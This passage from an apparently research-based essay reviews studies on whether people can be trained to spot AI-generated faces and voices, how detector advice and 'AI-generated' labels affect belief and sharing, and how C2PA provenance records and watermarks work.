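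Training employees to notice fraud has been less successful, at least with email. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and trained some employees when they fell for one. On average, the failure rate in later tests was less than two percentage points lower for trained employees than for untrained ones. This is a point in favour of fixed procedures, which don't depend on employees noticing anything, although the experiment didn't test any.

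A similar experiment could test call-backs. A company that already sends its staff fake phishing emails could place mock calls in a consenting executive's cloned voice and randomly assign some departments to a mandatory call-back rule. It could count unauthorised payments in each group and how often employees skipped the call-back because the caller sounded like their boss.

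## Training people to spot generated faces and voices

People can check who contacted them without judging a face or voice by calling back on a number they already trust. But a moderator reviewing new accounts, or someone who has just heard from a stranger on a dating site, may have only a picture. Several research teams have tried to teach people in that position to spot generated faces, usually by showing them the mistakes that image generators make.

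### A five-minute lesson

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a lesson of about five minutes. Participants saw six generated faces, one at a time, each with a note on its flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd join between hair and skin. They then judged ten faces and learned after each answer whether they were right. Finally, they saw the flawed examples again.

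The test used 80 faces from StyleGAN3, Nvidia's successor to StyleGAN2, and 80 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ. In one version, people had up to ten seconds to say whether a single face was real. In the other, they saw a generated face beside a photograph and picked the generated one. The researchers gave both versions to super-recognisers and to ordinary people recruited online. Different people took each version with and without the lesson. The researchers also tested volunteers with ordinary scores on face-recognition tests, but didn't train them.

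In the table, a negative c means a lean towards answering "real". (Gray and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

| Group | Generated faces caught, one at a time | d′ | c | Pairs judged correctly | d′ in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 | −0.32 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | 0.74 | 0.02 | 64% | 0.58 |
| People recruited online, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 | −0.34 | 42% | −0.32 |
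| People recruited online, lesson | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% | −0.09 |
| Volunteers, no lesson | 30% | −0.47 | −0.38 | 42% | −0.31 |

The people recruited online began with a d′ well below zero, meaning they judged generated faces to be real more often than real ones (hyperrealism). The lesson raised their d′ to about zero, so they were still guessing. Super-recognisers began near zero and became moderately good at telling the faces apart. Trained ordinary people ended up roughly where untrained super-recognisers had started, so an organisation that checks pictures might gain as much from choosing the right staff as from training the staff it has.

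The percentages for single faces cover only generated ones, and people can catch more of those just by becoming more suspicious of every face. By a rough estimate from the published d′ and c, ordinary people accepted about 54% of real photographs as real without the lesson and 49% with it. Super-recognisers accepted about 63% either way, so they caught more generated faces without rejecting more real ones.

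The paired test controls for suspicion more directly. One face in every pair is generated, so doubting every face doesn't help, and there is no c to report. The lesson still raised d′, but only by about half as much as it did with single faces.

Trained people also took longer to answer. With single faces, ordinary people typically took 1.6 seconds without the lesson and 3.0 with it, while super-recognisers took 2.2 and 4.3. Among the trained ordinary people, the slower ones tended to have higher sensitivity (a correlation of 0.32). Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people looking more carefully, which telling them to slow down might also achieve.

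A larger weakness is that Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained people separately instead of assigning them at random. The trained super-recognisers had slightly lower scores on some face-recognition tests than the untrained ones, so they probably weren't better to begin with. But the two groups could have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

### What happened when researchers assigned people at random

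Nightingale and Farid's second experiment, from 2022, had the same weakness. They gave 219 people a short tutorial on the flaws in generated faces and told them after every answer whether they were right. Accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 48.2% in their first experiment.

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces*, point out that the tutorial, the feedback or differences between the two groups could have produced this gain of about 11 points. They also note that Nightingale and Farid had discarded generated faces with obvious flaws, and so had largely removed what the tutorial taught people to look for.

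Bray and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They randomly assigned 280 people, mostly young Europeans, to one of four groups. One group looked through 20 generated faces, labelled as such. Another read a list of ten "tell-tale features", including mismatched earrings and distorted text, with examples of each. A third read the same list and saw reminders under every face during the test. The control group spent the time ranking greeting messages. Everyone then judged 20 faces, drawn at random from 50 photographs and 50 unselected StyleGAN2 images.

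| Preparation | Genuine faces recognised | Generated faces caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 68.4% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| Labelled generated faces | 59.6% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| List of features | 65.8% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| List of features and reminders | 60.5% | 69.1% | 64.3% |

People who saw the reminders caught 17 points more of the generated faces than the control group but recognised eight points fewer of the genuine ones. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. (Gray and colleagues give the control group's accuracy as 51%, but that is its score on generated faces alone.)

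The advice may still have helped a little. Bray and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a moderate effect but not a small one, and the differences in d′ narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. But they argue that a gain of a couple of points would have little practical value.

Some tips worked much better than others. When people gave mismatched earrings as their reason for calling a face generated, they were right about eight times for every time they were wrong. For strange clothing fabric, the ratio was about five to one. The most common reason people gave was accessories that didn't make sense, but they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The good tips apply to few pictures, though, since many people wear no earrings and a fraudster can choose a portrait without them.

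The participants also had better conditions than most people do online. They saw each face at 720 by 720 pixels and spent an average of 78 seconds on each question, including time to explain their answer. Bray and colleagues note that Instagram limits profile pictures to 110 by 110 pixels, a size at which an odd earring would be hard to see.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, participants were also randomly assigned, and those who had a short training session were 2.79 points more accurate than those who had none. Here too, training made people better at spotting generated faces but worse at recognising real ones.

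The two experiments that assigned people at random found gains of less than five points, while the other two found larger gains. Random assignment may not fully explain the difference. Gray and colleagues and Nightingale and Farid gave feedback, but Bray and colleagues did not. Apart from Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers, untrained participants in the two studies with feedback also scored below 50%, which left more room to improve.

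### Catching more fakes by doubting everyone

A lesson can increase the number of generated faces people catch without teaching them anything about faces. Suppose someone judges 100 photographs and 100 generated faces, and calls 60 of the photographs and 40 of the generated faces real. They have caught 60 generated faces and wrongly doubted 40 real people. Their sensitivity is about 0.5, and they have no bias toward answering "real" or "generated".

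Now suppose a lesson makes the person warier but no better at telling generated faces from photographs. They raise their threshold for accepting a face as real until they catch 80 of the 100 generated faces. With the same sensitivity, they now accept only 37 of the photographs, so they wrongly doubt 63 real people instead of 40. Their total of right answers falls from 120 to 117, but a trainer who counted only the generated faces would report a rise from 60% to 80%.

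The drawback is greater where most faces are genuine. If five out of 100 profiles on a dating site had generated pictures, the lesson would help this person catch four of them instead of three. It would also make them doubt 22 more of the 95 genuine members, 60 instead of 38.

McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025), in *AI Synthesised Faces*, gave some participants a tutorial on the flaws in generated faces and then tested everyone on photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. In their preliminary analysis, trained participants were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% for untrained participants. But d′, which measures how well people distinguish real faces from generated ones, was 0.34 with training and 0.26 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training shifted response bias by more than half a standard deviation towards answering "generated".

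Training could raise accuracy without improving sensitivity if the test contained more generated faces than photographs. The figures fit a test in which about two thirds of the faces were generated, as they would be with equal numbers of photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. They also imply that trained participants caught about 77% of the generated faces, compared with 55% for untrained participants, but accepted only about 35% of the photographs as real, compared with 56%. With equal numbers of real and generated faces, both groups would have been right about 55% of the time.

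According to Ivory and colleagues, the training in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* similarly made people more sceptical but didn't improve their judgements.

Some added suspicion is reasonable, since untrained people usually lean towards "real". Bray and colleagues' control group labelled an average of 8.4 out of 20 faces as generated when about ten were, and the trained groups came closer to ten. But training adjusts people's suspicion to the mix of faces in the test. Someone who learns to expect half of all faces to be generated, and still expects it on a site where few are, will wrongly doubt many real people.

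Warnings can have the same effect without any training. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched one generated video among five, with no warning, were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only genuine videos. Among participants warned that at least one video was fake, 21.6% picked out only the generated video, and nearly half flagged more than one.

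People don't seem to lack motivation. Bray and colleagues describe an experiment with generated videos in which some participants could earn extra money for doing well and others read about the harm such videos cause. Neither made participants more accurate.

### Training on the whole face

Another approach is to teach people to notice the qualities they normally misread, such as good proportions, rather than flaws. Amy Dawel led this research and also worked on the lens-model and super-recogniser studies. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, she says that training on flaws has had limited success, partly because generators make fewer of them and fraudsters may avoid pictures that have them.

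According to the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, the training covers six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 participants in the main experiment improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers tested them on faces that hadn't appeared in the training and used a separate group to check that practice alone didn't explain the gain.

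For accuracy to nearly double, it must have started at about 50% or lower. If it started well below 50%, as it did for Miller and colleagues' participants, people could already see a difference between real and generated faces but were drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Teaching them to reverse that conclusion should be much easier than teaching them to see something new. A starting point that low would also explain why this lesson worked so much better than Bray and colleagues' list of features, since the control group in that study was already right 60% of the time.

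The approach works only if generated faces keep differing from real ones in the same direction. Firefly's faces, unlike StyleGAN2's, seem slightly more distinctive than real ones, so people trained to suspect unremarkable faces could do worse on them than untrained people. Attractiveness may be a safer cue, since both older and newer generators tend to make attractive faces, but using it would also lead people to suspect real faces that are attractive.

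### Whether the skill lasts and carries over

Few researchers have tested whether people keep what they learn. Gray and colleagues tested participants straight after the lesson and say they can't call it a lasting intervention without a follow-up. They cite a 2024 preprint by Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, *Enhancing human detection of real and AI generated hyperrealistic faces*, in which training had a large effect that lasted at least 20 days. That is encouraging for a short lesson, but people who check pictures for a living would need the skill for much longer, and the generators may change in that time.

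Gray and colleagues found that people who practised on single faces then did better with pairs too. With single faces, training raised accuracy by more than ten points on 55 of the 80 generated faces for super-recognisers and on 47 for ordinary people. But the generated faces in both the lesson and the tests came from StyleGAN3, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help with images from another generator.

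Training people to look for the small flaws that Guo and colleagues found in GAN images, such as mismatched earrings, probably wouldn't help them much with GPT-5's portraits, which rarely have these flaws. Someone trained to check earrings might even take a matching pair as a sign that the picture was real.

Morphs blend photographs of two people so that both can use the same passport. Research on them offers a closer test of what happens when the flaws disappear. Gray and colleagues cite two experiments on teaching people to spot morphs. In 2018, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues left blurred hair and jawlines in the images, and training people to look for these flaws improved their detection. In 2019, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues removed such flaws, and training people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, had no effect.

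Gray and colleagues suggest that their participants did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than StyleGAN2. But Guo and colleagues' untrained participants found StyleGAN3 faces easier to spot than StyleGAN2 faces. It is therefore hard to predict from one study how trained people would do with another set of pictures.

### Voices

Researchers have tried similar lessons with voices, but with less success. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) randomly chose half of their participants to hear five generated clips, labelled as such, before the test, and let them replay the clips as often as they liked. The other participants spent the time listing possible uses for generated speech and saying whether they expected its effects to be good or bad. Ivory and colleagues count this among the studies in which training brought little improvement.

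Ivory and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Müller, Pizzi and Williams, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, as evidence that telling people whether they were right about each voice makes them marginally more accurate. In Ivory and colleagues' own experiment, participants heard four genuine and four generated voices with labels, then practised with feedback on a few more, but were still right only 54% of the time. The experiment had no group that skipped the preparation, so it can't show how much the preparation helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to make participants reliable.

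One difficulty is deciding what to teach. People often judge a voice by its inflection, but doing so didn't make participants in Ivory and colleagues' study more accurate. Many people also take an accent as a sign of a real speaker because they assume that AI can't produce a convincing one. A lesson could correct that belief, but it would be hard to say what should replace it. Cloning weakened accents in Zhou and colleagues' study and slightly strengthened them in Adank and Wang's, so a tip about accent strength that helped with one set of clones would mislead people about the other.

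Training people to spot generated faces is unlikely to help them spot generated voices. In an experiment by Ivory and colleagues, people who were good at spotting generated faces were hardly any better than others with voices. The researchers therefore advise police and forensic specialists not to assume that skill with one carries over to the other, and would limit expert testimony to the medium in which a witness has shown expertise. However, the experiment compared skills that people already had and didn't test whether training in one improves the other. The voices were also so hard to judge that many scores were close to guessing, so only a strong relationship between the two skills would have shown up.

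### Detectors as advisers

Instead of training people, an organisation could give them a detector, which is software that estimates whether an image, video or recording is generated. Groh, Epstein and colleagues tested this with videos in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). Participants judged each video, saw the detector's estimate, and could then change their answer. They were more accurate with the detector than either people or the detector alone, because people and the detector tended to make different mistakes. But when the detector was wrong, seeing its estimate often made them less accurate.

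Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, measured the effect of wrong advice more closely. They showed 295 people 80 faces from Nightingale and Farid's set, half of them generated, choosing faces that the 2022 participants had judged correctly 64% to 84% of the time. A card beside each face gave a prediction. Some participants believed the predictions came from an AI system, and others believed they came from people. The researchers had made up the predictions, and half were wrong.

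On average, participants followed the advice on 30.3 of the 40 faces for which it was right and 17.3 of the 40 for which it was wrong, so they judged 76% of the first group correctly and 57% of the second. Overall they were right 66% of the time, about the same as the 67% baseline that Pearson and colleagues took from the 2022 participants. Whether the advice seemed to come from AI or from people made no detectable difference.

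Participants followed the advice more often when it was right, which Pearson and colleagues call a strategic use of advice. But participants still accepted more than two in five wrong predictions on fairly easy faces. Those who said they had always used the advice were right 62% of the time, compared with 70% for those who said they had ignored it. The researchers didn't assign people to use or ignore the advice, so the second group may have been better at judging faces.

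The researchers define a "hit" as a right answer after right advice and a "false alarm" as a wrong answer after wrong advice, so their c of −0.28 measures a lean towards following the advice, whichever answer it gave. They report it as a lean towards answering "real". Their d′ measures how well people told good advice from bad. It was lower among people with a more favourable view of AI, but only when they thought the advice came from an AI system.

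These results allow a rough estimate of when a detector would help. If q is the share of its advice that is right, and people follow good and bad advice as often as Pearson and colleagues' participants did, their accuracy would be:

accuracy = 0.76q + 0.57(1 − q)

With a detector that is right half the time, people are about 66% accurate, as in the experiment. Their accuracy passes the 67% baseline once the detector is right a little more than half the time. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, they would reach about 74%, which is better than they would do alone but much worse than the detector, because they would ignore a lot of its good advice.

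People might learn to rely more on a detector that was usually right, so 74% may be too low. But Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people working with a simulated face-recognition system did worse than the system alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers and failed to catch its mistakes. Improving on a detector seems to depend on being able to tell when it is wrong, which most people can't do reliably with these faces.

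Bray and colleagues explain that detectors work well on images similar to those in their training data but may fail on images from a new generator, and that an attacker can alter a picture specifically to mislead them. A detector is therefore most likely to be wrong about pictures from the newest generators, and someone trained to spot the flaws of older ones would be poorly placed to overrule the detector.

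## What viewers do when content is labelled as generated

Platforms can label content with a short notice that AI made or altered it, so that viewers don't have to work this out themselves. Laws such as the EU's AI Act now require such labels on some generated content. A viewer who reads and believes the label may still trust the person shown or act on what that person says.

### A label on a face

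Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tried to separate the effect of a face's origin from the effect of what viewers believe about it. They first asked 169 people to rate 320 Stable Diffusion portraits on how AI-made they looked, and kept the 82 that people reliably judged to be generated.

The researchers then ran 240 trials with each of 30 new participants, half with generated faces and half with photographs. Each face appeared for four seconds, with no label or with a small box reading "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". The labels were often false, so some photographs were labelled "Made with AI". Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and a camera tracked eye movements.

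EEG signals averaged over many trials form waves that psychologists associate with different stages of processing. A wave 200 to 350 milliseconds after the face appeared, linked to noticing something unexpected, tended to be larger when there was a label. A slightly later wave, linked to reassessing what one sees, tended to be larger when the label contradicted the face. A third, linked to emotional engagement, did not change. None of the three differed between generated faces and photographs.

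The labels' effects on brain activity were tiny (under 0.2 microvolts), and the range of plausible values for each included zero. The eye-movement results were firmer. When a label was present, people looked at each point for about 5% less time. They also looked at about 4% more points on generated faces, but no more on photographs.

Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that realistic generated faces give viewers no reliable cue to their origin, so viewers depend on the label. This is doubtful because the researchers kept the faces that people found easy to recognise. Also, a label can seem wrong only to someone who has some idea where the face came from. Perhaps the brain measures missed a difference that viewers could see.

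The experiment didn't measure trust, but an earlier study is more relevant to it. Eiserbeck and others, whose study Mitrevska and colleagues describe, showed people genuine photographs presented as either authentic or generated. When people believed a smile was generated, most of the usual early emotional response to it disappeared. Their response to angry faces was the same either way. Since smiling makes people look more trustworthy, a label that weakens the response to a smile could also lower trust.

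In *Are natural faces merely labelled as artificial trusted less?*, Liefooghe, Oliveira and Leisten (2023) measured trust directly by showing people genuine faces, some of them labelled as artificial. People trusted the labelled faces less but remembered them just as well. *Faces Merely Labelled as Artificial are Trusted Less*, a preprint of the first three experiments, reports 399 participants in total.

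In a later experiment, each participant judged only faces labelled artificial or only faces labelled natural, and the difference in trust disappeared. Mitrevska and colleagues describe a similar result with Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Labels may therefore matter more in a feed where only some posts have them than on a single picture from a stranger.

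Merely mentioning generated faces can make people doubt real ones. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, 150 people rated 109 photographs and were then told, falsely, that some of them were AI-generated. When they looked at the photographs again, most people judged many of them fake.

These experiments show that what viewers believe about where content came from can by itself lower their trust in it. They don't show whether a label would cancel the 0.34-point advantage in trustworthiness that Nightingale and Farid found for unlabelled generated faces. Testing that would require people to rate both generated and genuine faces, with and without labels.

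### A warning before a false video

Unlike a portrait, a video can show someone confessing to a crime. Viewers who know the video is fake have no reason to believe the confession. To test whether they would disregard it, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) made their own videos for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

In the first two experiments, a fictional official called John Carter appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had made the video by swapping one actor's face for another's. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat in a video made entirely with a generative model. The researchers also filmed genuine versions with the same scripts. Some participants first saw a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video".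 Others saw a general warning that such videos exist, or no warning. A control group watched a version of the bribery video in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the admission.

The table shows how many participants in the second and third experiments judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason. Each group had between 34 and 60 people.

| Video | Warning | Official took a bribe | Influencer ate meat |
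|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Generated | General | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Generated | Specific | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Genuine | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine | General | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Genuine | Specific (false) | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Admission drowned out | None | 10.4% | Not tested |

Participants also rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, guilt ratings were 2.14 for participants who saw the generated video without a warning, 0.62 for those who saw it with the specific warning, and −0.29 for the control group. By these figures, the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect.

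Some viewers are influenced by a video even when they believe a warning that it is fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said they thought the video was fake. They still rated the official's guilt at 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of them relied on what he said in the video. In the other two experiments, 45% and 50% of those who knew the video was fake did the same.

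Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for cases where information keeps shaping people's judgements after they learn it is false. One theory is that a correction leaves a gap in their account of what happened, and they keep using the discredited version because they have nothing better to replace it with.

A simpler explanation is that the participants were following a story. They knew nothing about John Carter except what the researchers had told them, and a confession in a fictional scenario may look like part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule this out, but they note that participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion. This is weak evidence against it, because people don't always report how they understood a task.

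In the second experiment, most people who had seen the specific warning and believed the video was fake didn't give the warning as a reason. 43% mentioned it, while 71% mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect. Yet people who had seen no warning rated the same video much less likely to be fake (0.27, compared with 1.88 on the same seven-point scale). The warning had probably led people to look for defects, or to treat oddities they would otherwise have ignored as signs of a fake.

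The general warning didn't make people more likely to think the generated video was fake, but it cut their ratings of the official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 for the generated video and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the genuine one. People seem to have given video less weight as evidence without deciding that the generated one was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

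A false specific warning can also discredit a genuine recording. In the second experiment, it made people lean towards thinking the genuine bribery video was fake. In the third, a false warning about the influencer's video had no detectable effect on whether people thought it was fake. A politician caught on camera might still gain from calling the footage a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

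### A better-informed jury

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Participants first read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a generated video in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. This gave them more information than John Carter's confession did, though the case was still fictional.

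The warning told people that the video was probably a deepfake and its content "likely to be false". It lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments, but warned participants still rated him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing.

The researchers also tried making the witness less credible. In one experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered guilt ratings but didn't make the warning more effective. The two together only about halved the effect that the video had with the doctor's introduction and no warning.

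In the other experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. British participants believed the witness more with the Indian accent, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and were less likely to think that video was fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in a generated voice more easily when they know the accent well. The experiment used only one generated voice for each accent, so the difference could also come from the particular voices.

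Damage to a reputation may also remain after a correction. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on a study in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling had faded by the end of the week. Media-literacy warnings had almost no effect.

### An AI label on an argument

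A fake video of a confession is worthless as evidence, but an argument can be just as good no matter who wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author.

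The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. At the low end of that range, the label would have reduced the messages' effect by less than a fifth.

The label changed people's beliefs about who wrote the message. Of the participants who saw it, 94.6% believed AI had written the message. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

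Content labelled as AI-written may be slightly less persuasive than content attributed to a human expert. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among people who believed what they had been told about the author, the gap was 1.8 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among older participants, it was about three points.

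The label's wording probably made the AI's messages more persuasive. In the published version of the paper, Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that "expert AI model" combines a disclosure with an endorsement. They also used evidence-based messages about policies on which few people have firm views. A plainer label on a more emotional appeal might reduce persuasion more.

Other research is divided. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to AI instead of a human. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

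The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Asking people how persuasive an argument is gives them a chance to express a dislike of AI, whereas comparing their views before and after reading it doesn't. Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of a political message poorly predict whether it changes their minds.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which the label made no significant difference, and Tomaino found that, on everyday matters of opinion, people gave way more readily to a partner described as an AI. The effect of disclosure in conversation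 may depend on the subject.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

A label can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may deceive. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of label in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a study of 7,579 Americans. They used real posts with generated images that fact-checkers had found misleading. One post showed Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. Each participant saw one post, said how likely they were to share or like it, did an unrelated task, and then rated whether its claim was true.

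In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. These effects are small. A randomly chosen person who saw the "AI-generated" label would be more sceptical than one who didn't about 54% of the time.

The second experiment combined the two kinds of label. Based on the published averages, "AI-generated" alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations, and a warning that the image "could mislead people" lowered it by about 0.21. Using both lowered it by 0.34, less than the sum of the two, apparently because the labels gave viewers some of the same information.

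Participants even rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "misleading" for working out whether the content was true. That makes sense for these posts, because the picture was the main evidence for the claim. Anyone who learns that AI made the picture of the arrest loses their reason to believe the scene took place.

The wordings differed more in their effect on sharing. "AI-generated" had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post in either experiment. In the first, the three labels that didn't mention AI all made people less willing to share or like a post. People share things for reasons other than accuracy, and a fake can still amuse them when they know how it was made.

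A platform that wants to limit the spread of a false picture may therefore need a stronger label, such as "misleading", but this is harder to apply because someone has to check the claim. Software or the creator's own declaration may be enough to establish that AI made an image. Stronger words can also be unfair to harmless content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to imply an intention to mislead, but understood "AI generated" as describing how the content was made.

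### Side effects on true claims and unlabelled pictures

Every post in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was false, so viewers were always right to disbelieve it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included true claims as well as false ones. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union news-like posts, some illustrated with photographs and some with generated images. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every generated image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

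The table compares the control group with the two groups that saw labels. The changes are approximate and are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Claim | Picture | Change in the share who believed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | Generated | 3 points lower |
| True | Generated | 5 points lower |
| False | Photograph | 3 points higher |
| True | Photograph | 1 point higher (could be chance) |

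The labels helped with false claims that had generated pictures, which is their intended use. But they did at least as much harm elsewhere, by lowering belief in true claims and raising belief in false claims with unlabelled photographs. Participants' overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41. (Here d′ measures sensitivity to truth, not to whether a picture is generated.)

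People seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. This could not help them in the experiment, where a generated picture was as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one. It might work better on a real platform if most generated news pictures there accompany false claims. The researchers had trouble finding generated pictures with true claims, and had to make them by rewriting the captions of false posts. Trusting unlabelled photographs would probably still mislead people on a real platform, because posting a genuine photograph with a false caption is an old and common trick.

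Evidence is mixed on whether labelling some content changes trust in unlabelled content. Studies of fact-checking labels have found an "implied truth effect", in which people trust unlabelled headlines more because they assume someone has checked them. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found no such effect when they labelled some headlines as AI-generated. The labels did reduce trust in true headlines and in headlines written by people, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article.

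People relied on labels even when some were wrong. Participants who saw both correct and incorrect labels were more likely to believe false claims shown with generated pictures than those who saw only correct labels, presumably because some of the pictures had no label. A partly effective labelling system could therefore help someone whose generated pictures escape labelling.

People didn't fully trust the labels, however. In the group with perfect labelling, 67.3% said they had noticed generated images without a label, although there weren't any. Across both groups that saw labels, 75.7% still wanted them on real social media.

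Viewers can also misread provenance records, which are signed data showing where a file came from and how it was edited. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and others that used indicators modelled on C2PA, the main industry standard. Participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. A valid record can show that a photograph was taken with a camera on a certain day, but the caption may still name the wrong city or war.

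### Which outcomes change

A label can change belief about origin, trust, or the effect of the content, and success with one doesn't guarantee the others.

| What people see | Belief about origin | Trust or credibility | Effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial" on a genuine face | Not reported | Lower when other faces are labelled natural | Not tested |
| Specific warning before a false video | Large change | Video seems less reliable | Smaller, but still substantial |
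| General warning before a video | No detectable change | Not measured directly | Smaller, even for genuine videos |
| AI named as author of an argument | Nearly everyone accepts it | Mixed results | No detectable change in the main experiment |
| "AI-generated" on a misleading picture | People say it explains how the picture was made | Picture seems less credible | Slightly less belief, no detectable change in sharing |

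A label may weaken content mainly when the content's persuasiveness depends on being genuine, which would explain much of this pattern. A policy argument loses little if a machine wrote it, while a picture of an arrest loses its value as evidence if it was generated. The false confession is an exception, since it should have lost all its persuasiveness and didn't. A label should help most when a caller clones a relative's voice to ask for money, because that request depends entirely on the voice being genuine, but the caller has good reason to leave the label off.

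## Whether provenance records and required labels reach the viewer

A label can affect only the people who see it. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a portrait of a woman who doesn't exist and posts it on Instagram. Unless the user says the picture is generated, viewers will see a label only if OpenAI marks the file, the mark is intact when the file reaches Instagram, and Instagram detects it and displays a notice. Companies mark files mainly with signed provenance records and invisible watermarks.

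### How a signed record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, and imgkey's *C2PA overview*, an anonymous explainer, describe how software creates a record. In the case of the portrait, the generator's software would do the following:

1. Write a list of statements about the picture, such as which model made it.
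2. Calculate a hash of the picture, which is a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
3. Combine this hash with hashes of the statements, and sign the result with a private key, a secret number that only the company has.
4. Store the signed bundle inside the image file.

C2PA advises companies to sign provenance records only at important moments, such as when software first makes a picture or exports an edited version, because signing takes some computing work.

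A platform that receives the file can check the record with the company's public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. Under an older version of the specification, the software first verifies the signature and its time-stamp, then looks up whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate, the document that links the key to a company. It then checks the record's statements, the records of any earlier versions, and finally the picture. If the picture's hash doesn't match the one in the record, the file has changed since the company signed it.

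A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed its statements about that exact file, but not that the statements are true. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, and a separate list sets out which signers to trust. OpenAI has little reason to lie when it says its own model made a picture, but more depends on the signer's honesty when a record describes a picture as a photograph.

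### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture itself. In a simple scheme, the software starts with a secret pattern that has a value of +1 or −1 for each pixel, and adds it faintly to the picture:

y = x + αw

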